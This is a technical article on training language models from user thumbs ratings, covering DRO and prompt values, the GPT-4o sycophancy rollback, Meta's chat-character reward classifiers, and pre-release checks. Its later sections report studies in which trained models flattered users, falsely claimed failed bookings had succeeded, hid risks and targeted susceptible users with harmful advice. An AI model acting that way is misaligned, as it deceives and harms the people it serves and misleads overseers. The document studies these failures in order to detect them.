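Paying people to rate the samples is expensive, since eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts would require 80,000 ratings. Paid raters may also judge differently from the users who wrote the prompts.

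The other option is to train a reward model on the log. The developer then has to learn the full reward function after all, with the weaknesses described earlier, and the exponential makes some of them worse. For example, if the model's errors are independent across responses and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2, then with a large sample they raise V̂(x) by 0.2²/(2β), which is 0.2 at β = 0.1. This lowers the average target log-ratio by 2, so a typical target probability is about seven times too small.

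Mixing human ratings with predicted ones is also risky. A reward model that predicts the average number of stars might give the reference responses scores between 3.2 and 4.4, since averages vary less than individual ratings. A human rating of five stars would then always have a rank of 1, and a human rating of three stars would always have a rank of 0. To avoid this, the developer has to score the logged responses with the reward model too, as QRPO does. The users' ratings then affect the policy only through the reward model.

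Popular prompts are an exception. If 50 users have rated different answers from the reference policy to the same question, the share of thumbs-ups directly estimates p(x), and the two-term formula gives Z(x) without a scorer. At a true rate of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.04. With β = 0.1, the estimated factor for a liked response would then usually fall between 7 and 17; the correct value is 10. The uneven click rates described earlier would distort this estimate, so the developer has to correct for them first.

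## Is the constant easier to learn than the reward function?

DRO doesn't need scores for new responses because it learns V(x) from the log. This saves work only if V(x) is easier to learn than r(x,y).

### The case that it is easier

A reward function has a value for every response to every prompt, while V(x) has one value per prompt. A network that estimates V(x) only has to learn, for example, that proofs are hard for this model and holiday greetings are easy. It doesn't have to distinguish a correct proof from one with a subtle mistake.

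With thumbs ratings, if a given response to a prompt always gets the same rating, V(x) depends only on the thumbs-up rate p(x), which an ordinary classifier can estimate. The classifier takes only the prompt as input and predicts whether the logged response got a thumbs-up. If the logged responses came from the reference policy, the classifier's average cross-entropy loss is lowest when it outputs p(x), and the two-term formula then gives V(x). No prompt needs more than one rating, because the classifier can pool ratings across similar prompts. If users approved 200 of 500 answers to different questions about spreadsheets, 0.4 is a reasonable estimate of p(x) for the next such question.

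The log-probability scale makes this even simpler. If q(x,y) is the chance that a response gets a thumbs-up, r = log q and β = 1, then

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) q(x,y) = p(x)

The normalising constant is the thumbs-up rate itself, and this holds even when people disagree about individual responses.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, provide some evidence that a network can learn such a rate. They trained models on mathematics and programming problems with FlowRL's kind of loss, but measured log-ratios from π_old, the copy of the policy that had just produced the responses. For a given current policy π, the best constant then satisfies

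β log Z(x) = p_old(x) + β KL(π_old ‖ π)

where p_old(x) is the share of π_old's answers that are correct. The last term averaged less than 0.004 throughout a training run, so β times the network's output was close to the success rate. At each step, they used this estimate to select problems that the model should solve about half the time. They also stored correct answers to problems where the estimate had been furthest off, and trained on them again. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the method's average accuracy was up to 29.1 per cent higher than GRPO's and up to 40.0 per cent higher than FlowRL's, in relative terms.

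These gains are indirect evidence, because reusing correct answers may have helped regardless of the constant. The network was also trained on several new, automatically checked answers to each selected problem, which a user log doesn't contain. It learned the average reward of a policy that had barely moved from π_old. For a policy trained to its optimum at β = 0.5, a success rate of 0.5 under π_old corresponds to a prompt value of 0.717.

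Still, the result weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that a new network cannot learn a useful function of the prompt within a typical run. They tested FlowRL, whose centred rewards leave the network little to learn, whereas Kim and colleagues' loss uses the raw rewards.

In *PowerFlow* (2026), starting a network of the same design from statistics of the reference model, instead of from zero, shortened the warm-up by about ten updates and made little difference to final performance. The network evidently finds the right overall magnitude quickly. But that magnitude is common to all prompts, so the result gives little evidence about whether the network learns the differences between prompts.

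A value network's task is also easier because the developer discards the network after training. It only has to be accurate on the prompts in the log, whereas a reward model has to score responses that the policy hasn't produced yet, including kinds that are absent from the reward model's training data.

### The case that it is not

Nobody can look at a prompt and report its V(x), so all evidence about V(x) comes from ratings of responses. A low rating may mean that the prompt is hard or that the response was bad.

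The classifier's estimate is also wrong if another model generated the responses in the log. In the earlier example of an old log, the older model gave the bad response 80 per cent of the time, so its thumbs-up rate was 0.2, while the reference policy's is 0.5. A classifier trained on that log learns 0.2, which at β = 0.5 gives V = 0.412 instead of 0.717. The training target would then make liked responses 3.2 times as likely, when the correct factor is 1.76, and the target probabilities would add up to 1.84 instead of 1.

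In theory, a developer could correct the rate by weighting each rating by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the older model that generated the logged responses. For long responses, these weights vary so much that a handful of ratings can determine the result, and the developer may no longer have the older model's probabilities. The developer could instead predict how users would have rated the reference policy's own responses, but that requires a reward model.

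### What a thumbs-up rate leaves out

Suppose the reward is the share q of people who approve of a response, and consider two prompts with a thumbs-up rate of 0.5. For the first, half the responses please everyone and the other half please nobody. For the second, every response pleases half of all people. If each logged response has a single click, the two prompts produce the same mix of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but their prompt values V differ. At β = 0.5, V is 0.717 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second.

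The two-term formula gives 0.717 for both. It averages exp(t/β), where t is the click (0 or 1), although the definition of Z(x) requires the average of exp(q/β). Exponentials give extra weight to high values, so random variation in the clicks raises the average:

average of exp(t/β) = 1 − p(x) + p(x) e^(1/β) ≥ average of exp(q/β)

For the prompt whose responses are all equally good, the optimal policy is the reference policy. But with V = 0.717, every response's target probability is only 0.65 times its probability under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the formula gives V = 0.931, and the target falls to about 1/74 of the reference probability.

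The thumbs-up rate p(x) therefore only limits V(x) to a range, from p(x) up to the value given by the two-term formula. For a rate of 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 0.525 at β = 5, but 0.5 to 0.931 at β = 0.1. A classifier that reads only prompts is accurate enough when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, V(x) depends on how approval varies between responses, which the developer has to learn from the responses.

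DRO doesn't have this bias, because its best V(x) is an ordinary average, in which noise in the ratings cancels out. As the policy learns, this average rises from 0.5 to 0.717 on the prompt with good and bad responses and stays at 0.5 on the other. DRO therefore can't find V(x) until the policy has learned how the reward differs between responses, even though V(x) was supposed to be easier to learn than those differences.

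### A policy and a constant together are a reward function

Take any policy π and any function V(x), and define

r̂(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + V(x)

This is a complete reward function, with a value for every prompt and response. DRO's loss, ½(r − r̂)², is half the squared-error loss used to train a reward model on stars. Under the coin-flip reading of thumbs, the cross-entropy loss is also the same as for a reward model. In both cases, the developer is training a reward model made up of a policy and a value network.

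The V(x) in this formula is automatically the correct prompt value for r̂, because

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = exp(V(x)/β) Σ_y π(y|x) = exp(V(x)/β)

If V(x) differs from the true prompt value, r̂ must differ from the true reward for at least some responses. Any reward function can be split into its optimal policy and its prompt value, so with flexible enough networks both approaches can represent the same rewards.

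Several papers use parts of this equivalence. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) constructs such a "secret" reward function for any aligned language model, even one developed without a reward function. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proves that, for agents that take many steps, β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy equals the optimal advantage of an action. For a single response, this advantage is the reward minus V(x). The policy alone therefore determines every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, and V(x) only adds the same amount to each response's reward.

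*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) shows that the constant is hard to avoid. Its method learns a score for single responses by training a classifier to tell whether a response came from the optimal policy or the reference policy. The best score is r/β − log Z(x), the log-ratio that training should aim for. But the loss multiplies each response's term by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so it still depends on the constant.

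DRO learns a policy and V(x), while the other approach learns a reward model and then a policy. Describing the choice as learning V(x) instead of the reward function is therefore misleading. V(x) is the smaller extra network, but DRO's policy still has to learn which responses are good, and it has to do so from the logged ratings alone. With a reward model, the policy can train on any number of new responses, although the information in their scores still comes from the same ratings.

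The algebra doesn't show whether a reward model or a policy generalises better from a limited log of ratings. A reward model computes one score from the whole response, while a policy has to represent the same score as a sum of small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens.

### One rated response per prompt

DRO's loss has a useless solution when every prompt in the log has one rated response. Set V(x) equal to that rating and leave the policy unchanged. The log-ratio is then zero, and the error is

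e = r − V(x) − β × 0 = r − r = 0

This holds for every example, so the loss is zero even though the policy has learned nothing. The uniqueness theorem from Richemond and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the log covers every response the reference policy can give.

Many other solutions also have zero loss, and the learning rates can decide which one training reaches. Suppose that V(x) and the log-ratio can adjust freely for each prompt. The response has a thumbs-up, V(x) starts at 0.5, and β = 0.5. Each step changes V(x) and the log-ratio in proportion to e, until e is zero:

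| Speed of V(x) relative to the log-ratio | Final V(x) | Factor for the liked response |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.583 | 2.30 |
| Equal | 0.833 | 1.40 |
| 50 times | 0.995 | 1.01 |

If the true thumbs-up rate is 0.5, the correct factor is 1.76, but nothing in the data favours it over the others.

DRO can therefore learn from such a log only if the value network cannot memorise individual prompts. When the network has to give similar prompts similar values, V(x) becomes roughly the average rating for that kind of prompt, and the policy learns from the difference between each rating and that average. A network that is too rigid misses real differences in difficulty, so the policy treats answers to hard prompts as bad answers, just as it does with one constant for all prompts.

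Training for a single pass limits memorisation, because the value network estimates V(x) for each prompt before training on that prompt's rating. For thumbs from the reference policy, a developer can also split the log in half, train a prompt classifier on each half, and use each classifier to compute V(x) only for the other half, so that no rating influences its own baseline. Splitting the log does not remove the bias from noisy thumbs described above, so this method is safest with a large β.

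A reward model has the same problem. If the training data has one response per prompt, the model can fit every rating by memorising prompts and ignoring responses. In reinforcement learning, it would then give all responses to a prompt the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Testing the model on new prompts doesn't necessarily reveal this. If half of the prompts have a thumbs-up rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a model that uses only the prompt can predict 90 per cent of the ratings correctly.

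### How a second response helps

Suppose now that the same prompt has one response with a thumbs-up and another with a thumbs-down. If the policy stays unchanged, V(x) would have to be both 1 and 0. The best compromise is 0.5, which leaves errors of 0.5 and −0.5 and an average loss of 0.125. The loss reaches zero only if

β (log-ratio₁ − log-ratio₂) = r₁ − r₂ = 1

so the policy has to learn the difference between the two responses, however flexible the value network is. If both responses have the same rating, the useless solution survives.

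Richemond and colleagues show more generally that once V(x) has its best value for the current policy, the remaining loss is half the variance of r − β × log-ratio across the responses to a prompt. Estimating this variance takes at least two responses. With two, the estimate gives a squared loss on the difference between their values of r − β × log-ratio. Replacing the difference in ratings with a plain preference then gives the loss of IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss.

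A value network that memorises every prompt turns DRO into regression on pairs, where the constant cancels. Learning V(x) therefore has an advantage over using pairs only if the network generalises from one prompt to another. The experiments by Richemond and colleagues don't test this ability separately, because several responses in their training data could share a prompt.

Removing the constant doesn't guarantee good training either. Liu and colleagues trained a model with a loss based on the variance within each group of responses, and found that the result was barely better than the starting model.

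### Where the errors go

An error in V(x) scales the target probabilities of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, whereas an error in a reward model can reverse the order of the responses. Suppose 60 per cent of people approve of one response and 50 per cent approve of another, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 2.7. If V(x) is too high by 0.1, both target probabilities are too small by a factor of 2.7, but the odds between them are still correct. If a reward model scores the better response 0.1 too low and the worse one 0.1 too high, the policy divides the odds by 2.7 instead of multiplying them.

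This seems to favour learning V(x), but it compares only part of DRO with the whole of a reward model. DRO's policy can also get the order wrong, because it has to learn the same differences from the same ratings. The fair comparison is between the two complete procedures:

| Error | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated level of a prompt's ratings is wrong | The error cancels between new responses to the prompt | All logged responses to the prompt become too likely or too unlikely |
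| A worse response gets a higher estimated reward | The policy learns the wrong order from the reward model | The policy learns the wrong order directly |
| The estimate is wrong for a kind of response that is not in the log | The policy may find such responses and produce more of them | The policy may produce more of them by accident, since nothing scores them |

If V(x) is too low for a whole topic, DRO pushes the policy towards imitating the logged answers on that topic, including the mediocre ones. If V(x) is too high, the policy moves away from the logged answers towards text that nobody has rated. DRO's advantage is that its policy does not search for responses that a flawed reward model overrates.

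### The missing comparison

None of the studies described so far trains a policy both ways on the same log of single ratings. Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO and with the starting model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* leaves out DRO, citing the lack of an open implementation, and describes joint training of two networks as less simple and less stable. Brantley and colleagues compared a computed V(x) with PPO and GRPO, but a program scored every answer, so no method had to learn the reward.

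The available theory doesn't separate the two problems either. Madhow and colleagues bound the error of a policy that uses estimated values in place of true ones. They measure the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. It is at most

(e^(2B)/2) × √(sum of the mean squared errors of the estimated values)

where B is the largest possible size of the reward divided by the penalty weight. For thumbs, centred so that rewards are −0.5 and 0.5, the factor in front of the square root is 3.7 at β = 0.5 and about 11,000 at β = 0.1. But the sum includes the value of every stage of generation, from the empty response to the finished one, and the value of a finished response is its reward divided by β. A policy that satisfies this bound has therefore needed good estimates of the reward as well as of V(x).

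An experiment could settle the question by starting with simulated users whose true approval rates are known. A large, separately trained model assigns each response a rate q, and each thumbs-up is a random draw with that probability. At β = 0.5, about 200 sampled responses per prompt are then enough to find the true Z(x) to within roughly 10 per cent. The researchers would train the same starting model in five ways on the same ratings:

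1. DRO with a learned V(x).
2. DRO with the true V(x).
3. DRO with one constant for all prompts.
4. A separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning.
5. Reinforcement learning with r̂, the reward function that consists of DRO's trained policy and value network.

Comparing DRO with the true V(x) to DRO with the learned one shows how much errors in the constant reduce performance. If the separate reward model outperforms DRO, reinforcement learning with r̂ can show why. If r̂ works as well as the separate reward model, both approaches have learned the rewards equally well, and the advantage comes from training on new responses. If r̂ does worse, the separate network is the better way to learn rewards from ratings.

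The experiment should use one, two or four rated responses per prompt while keeping the total number of ratings fixed. The logged responses should come from the reference policy in some runs and from an older model in others. Each method needs its own tuning, and the experiment should compare the methods' true approval rates at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. A final test with real users would need about 10,000 ratings per method to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points when approval is near 50 per cent.

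## How training on user ratings fails and how to check for it

Training on user ratings can go wrong because the developer misjudges how high a prompt's ratings tend to be, V(x), or because users give the worse of two responses the higher rating. Users may prefer flattery to a correct answer, for example, and flattery was involved in the best-known public failure. A better estimate of V(x) helps only with the first problem, because V(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt.

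### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. On 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

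OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the relative weights of those signals affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a plain one, the thumbs signal scores it 0.1 above, and β = 0.1. The table shows what the optimal policy does to the odds of flattery:

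| Weight of the primary signal | Weight of the thumbs signal | Combined advantage of flattery | Odds of flattery change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 1.28 |

Neither signal has changed, but once the primary signal's weight falls below a third, training increases flattery instead of reducing it.

The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that they may have contributed to the flattery in combination. The company didn't report how much weight each change had or test results with single changes removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed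 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training has taught a model to collect thumbs-ups, a high thumbs-up rate is weak evidence that its answers are better. None of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

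The company promised to add tests for flattery, to try new models on volunteers first, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. The last promise addresses the decision that failed here, but the account gives no evidence yet that any of them work.

### Thumbs predictors in Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons. The team also trained classifiers on users' behaviour, using the same cross-entropy loss as the thumbs reward models described earlier. One of these classifiers predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up.

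At first the thumbs-up classifier looked promising. In a small study it correlated well with the main reward model and gave similar win rates between versions. The team nevertheless concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but clicked on the concrete answer that followed. The classifier therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.
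- Users typically clicked at the end of a conversation, where thanks, farewells and flattery are common. The classifier rewarded these.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between types of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier could predict ratings by recognising the task instead of judging the response.
- The classifier relied too much on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns and too little on the latest response.

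Nie and colleagues give no measurements of these biases, but another project on Meta's assistant found something similar. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts "love" reactions. It was trained on a million conversations, a tenth of which had a "love" reaction. The responses it scored highly were often emotional farewells, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers considered it useful only for improving tone or style.

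In a real product, approval rates differ between tasks, so a classifier can learn to recognise the task and predict its approval rate instead of learning which responses are good. When reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, such scores cancel out and contribute nothing.

The shortcut causes problems when a developer compares scores between prompts. For example, Meta's rejection sampling generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the best one as a training example if its score passes a fixed threshold. If a classifier scored every role-play response 0.9 and every generated image 0.6, a threshold of 0.75 would accept a response to every role-play prompt and reject every image, regardless of quality. Even among responses to the same prompt, a flirtatious reply to a neutral message could score higher because it makes the conversation look like role-play.

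The team had a related problem with its main reward model, because comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine how high that prompt's scores should be overall. Long conversations got systematically lower scores. When the researchers selected the prompts with the lowest average scores as the hardest, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. They switched to selecting prompts whose responses varied most in score. This avoids the problem because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change their variance.

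### Version 12 and the limits on optimisation

Version 12 was the team's failed experiment. In offline tests on user traffic, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, against 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On internal traffic the figure fell to 43.7 per cent. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) rose by only 0.05 per cent, and engagement depth (the amount of use among people who used them) fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent.

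Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. Emoji use had also risen sharply. They don't report that the thumbs-up classifier was part of version 12's reward, so the failure is evidence about over-optimizing learned rewards in general, not about thumbs ratings in particular.

The team then set a ceiling of 65 per cent for the reward model's win rate, with 60 as the ideal, and treated a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. It used the thumbs-up classifier, together with one that predicts whether the user continues the conversation, only as an extra score for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. Engagement trends were positive again in versions 13 to 15. This is only weak evidence that the remedy worked, because the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data. Engagement is also a doubtful measure of success, since flattery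 can increase it.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove a bias. In another test, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, and now clean the training prompts as well.

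### Learning which users to manipulate

Flattery is a mild way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback can produce more serious harm. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Language models also played the users, in most cases the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 128,000 opening prompts covered four situations:

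- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drinking or gambling. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
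- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

In each training round, the researchers collected one conversation from each of 160 starting points per environment, labelled the highest-rated sixteenth as liked and the lowest-rated sixteenth as disliked, and ran one pass of KTO with β = 0.1. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

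The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible and included each user's character traits in the prompt. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and gave harmful advice only to them. This happened even when the researchers did not tell the model that these users were gullible.

A small minority can have this effect because the optimal policy for a prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. If the prompt shows a user's traits, ratings from users without those traits don't offset that user's ratings. Suppose that susceptible users approve 90 per cent of harmful answers and 30 per cent of honest ones, while everyone else approves 5 per cent of harmful answers and 80 per cent of honest ones. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 400 for susceptible users. If the prompt doesn't show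 who is susceptible, the average approval rates are 6.7 per cent for harmful answers and 79 per cent for honest ones, and the policy divides those odds by about 1,400 for everyone.

Hiding user traits therefore prevents targeting in this example, but only because the majority prefers honest answers. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces targeting when traits are visible. It contrasts this with training in which users' goals are hidden, which it describes as the default when models learn to be empathetic. It also cites theoretical work showing that when these goals are hidden, preference learning optimises an average over user types. That average favours validation if most users want it.

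The main weakness of the experiments by Williams and colleagues is that the users were simulated. The researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers, so the results show what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. In a study with real people, Wen and colleagues found a milder problem, which is that training on human feedback can teach models to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right.

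### Safety data and filters help only partly

As the first of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training. Even when these data made up 75 per cent of the training set, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell. But scores on public safety tests improved, so the remedy made a harmful model look safer.

They also had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations before training. The screening model answered a general question about harm in one version, applied a list of written principles in another and gave a harm score from 1 to 5 in a third. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as disliked examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking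 instead, which is harder to detect.

Filtering failed in the booking and advice conversations because the screening model missed much of the subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political conversations, the screening model removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the policy still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

### When a model keeps learning from its users

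A product can repeat this training every day, so mistakes in one round affect the data for the next. Kongsilp studied this with small Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each simulated day, a model attempted 30 tasks, then trained overnight, mainly to imitate the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs of up to a simulated year.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop with scores from 0 to 100, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model started at about 13. The table shows average scores after 14 days in the first experiment:

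| What decided which attempts the model imitated | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined. In the year-long runs they never recovered, while the one run trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64.

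Kongsilp then made the simulated users more polite and used a separate, frozen classifier to interpret their reactions. Three of the five runs fell to scores of 0 to 3 on the first day and stayed there. In each of those three, the classifier had misclassified one to three cases of a user politely giving up as successes. Across three versions of the classifier, 7 of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and 6 of those 7 ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the classifier had never accepted any attempt.

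The remedy was to ignore unclear reactions, using a new classifier that first detected whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints misclassified as success fell from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent, but the share of plain acceptances recognised also fell, from 70 to 59 per cent. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most a tenth of their training examples were failures. They were trained on about two attempts a day, compared with 20 in the runs trained on true outcomes, but Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

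Users' reactions, even when interpreted perfectly, are an unreliable measure of success if the users can't see the result. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, customers often thanked the agent after it had made the wrong change in a database they couldn't see. Eighty per cent of the accepted conversations were failures, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days. It also fell, to 13 per cent, when the model trained on true outcomes, so user feedback doesn't explain the whole decline. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent is not statistically significant.

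These results may not carry over to large chatbots, because the users were simulated and the models learned little in WebShop beyond completing a purchase. Still, a developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should give more weight to tasks where users can check the result, such as code they have run. A classifier of user reactions cannot tell a polite thumbs-up from an approving one unless the user also writes something.

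*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer filter for written feedback. A language model splits each message into corrections that any good answer must respect, optional refinements, and parts that should cause no positive update. Corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a second component learns when the refinements apply. A bare compliment doesn't mention any property of the answer, so under these rules the model should learn nothing from it, which removes one way it could learn to flatter users. The paper reports strong results on two benchmarks of learning from user feedback, but these don't show that the method prevents manipulation.

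### Check the prompt value

A developer can check for several of these failures before release. The checks below, of V(x) and of response probabilities, follow from the mathematics, but no study described so far has measured how reliably they detect problems.

Developers can check a learned V(x) by holding some prompts out of training, grouping them by topic and comparing each group's average V(x) with its share of thumbs-ups. If a thumbs-down counts as 0 and a thumbs-up as 1, and the rated responses came from the reference policy, the average should lie between the thumbs-up rate and the value from the two-term formula. For example, if β = 0.5 and users approve 40 per cent of coding answers and 90 per cent of casual replies, V(x) should average between 0.40 and 0.63 for coding and between 0.90 and 0.95 for casual conversation.

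A value network that gives 0.7 for both topics has in effect learned a single constant, which is too high for coding and too low for casual conversation. If V(x) matches individual ratings on training prompts but misses the approval rates on held-out ones, the network has memorised its data. With 400 ratings per topic, chance alone can move a measured rate by up to five percentage points, so small mismatches are weak evidence of a problem.

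If the method models the probability of a thumbs-up, the check is instead to compare the average predicted probability, σ(β × log-ratio + V(x)), with the share of thumbs-ups in each group. Uneven click rates don't distort this comparison, since both numbers cover only the people who clicked.

### Shift some ratings and retrain

Adding a constant to every rating of a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a training method that handles V(x) properly should produce nearly the same policy after the shift. One can test this by adding 0.5 to all the ratings on one topic, retraining from the same starting model, and comparing the average log-ratio of the logged responses on that topic with its value in the original run. A third run, with the original ratings and a different random seed, shows how much the result varies by chance.

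The method has a problem if the shift changes the log-ratios much more than the new seed does. If the method does not correct for the shift at all, every target probability on the topic grows by a factor of exp(0.5/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.5. If V(x) absorbs half of the shift, the factor is still 1.6. Shifting the ratings for a whole topic works better than shifting them for random prompts, because a value network can learn that one topic has higher ratings but cannot predict which prompts were picked at random.

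KTO and BCO accept only likes and dislikes, so a developer can't add 0.5 to the ratings. Deleting a random half of the dislikes on one topic has a similar effect. It doubles the odds of a thumbs-up for every response on that topic, which adds 0.69 to each reward if the reward is the log-odds. For the comparison run, the developer should delete as many ratings from the same topic, chosen at random from likes and dislikes together, so that both runs have the same number of examples.

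### Check what the reward model has learned

Developers can check whether a reward model has learned only to recognise the task by training a small model to predict its scores from the prompt alone. If the small model predicts almost all of the variation in scores on new prompts, the reward model is probably ignoring the responses.

Some prompts have higher approval rates than others, so a strong link between prompt and score is not always a fault. Suppose half the prompts have a thumbs-up rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and a given response always gets the same rating. The ratings have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the difference between prompts. The prompt would therefore explain 64 per cent of the variance in even a perfect reward model's scores.

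The developer should also test whether the reward model can rank different responses to the same prompt. To do this, the developer can sample several responses to each prompt, have people choose the better of two, and count how often the reward model agrees. Agreement near 50 per cent means that the model cannot rank them, even if it predicts ratings well across the whole log. A simpler test, which needs no human comparisons, is to replace each response with an answer to a different question. If the reward model's scores hardly fall, they depend mostly on the prompt.

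Test pairs for the biases in Meta's classifiers can be more specific, such as a clarifying question against a long guess, or a correct answer with and without a warm farewell. A reward model that consistently scores the long guess or the farewell higher will train the policy to produce them.

### Track liked and disliked responses separately

During training, it helps to compute the average log-ratio on held-out prompts separately for liked and disliked responses, because a single curve would hide the difference between good and bad training. With a thumbs-up rate of 0.5 and β = 0.5, the right targets are 0.57 for liked responses and −1.43 for disliked ones. The average over all responses is then −0.43, so an overall decline is normal.

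| Liked responses | Disliked responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More likely | Less likely | Training moves in the right direction |
| More likely | More likely | V(x) is too low, and the policy imitates the log |
| Less likely | Less likely | V(x) is too high, or a loss on pairs controls only the gap |
| Less likely | More likely | The labels are reversed, or the code has an error |

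If well-rated and badly rated responses both become less likely during training, the developer should read a sample of new responses before continuing. These explanations apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With quantile rewards and a very small β, both kinds of response are expected to become less likely.

The curves should be separate for each topic, since V(x) can be too low on one topic and too high on another while the averages look right. Training can also push the log-ratios too far in the right direction, as when liked responses have a log-ratio of 3 and the target is 0.57.

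### Test for flattery before release

None of the checks so far detects flattery that users rate highly. To test for this, a developer can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's opinion, for example by asking for feedback on the same essay as its proud author and as a sceptical reader. Other prompts can contain a false claim or a harmful plan that the user is keen on. The developer then runs all the prompts on the model before and after training on ratings. If the new model's verdict on the essay depends more on who is asking, or if it agrees with more of the false claims, the developer should not release the update.

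Public tests can miss manipulation learned from user ratings. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate users often scored no worse than the original model on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were vulnerable to manipulation, there was no difference in scores. The test prompts should therefore resemble the conversations used in training and include many vulnerable users.

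Random sampling can miss such targeting. If a model gives harmful advice in half of its conversations with a susceptible 2 per cent of users, about 1 per cent of all conversations are harmful, and a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. A better test is to send the model the same message from two users who differ only in how easily others influence them. If the model consistently supports a harmful plan more for one user than for the other, that is a reason to stop the release.

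People should review these answers alongside automatic judges, which missed subtle manipulation in the booking and advice conversations. The model's written reasoning is not a safe substitute for this review. When Williams and colleagues let a manipulative model reason before answering, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.
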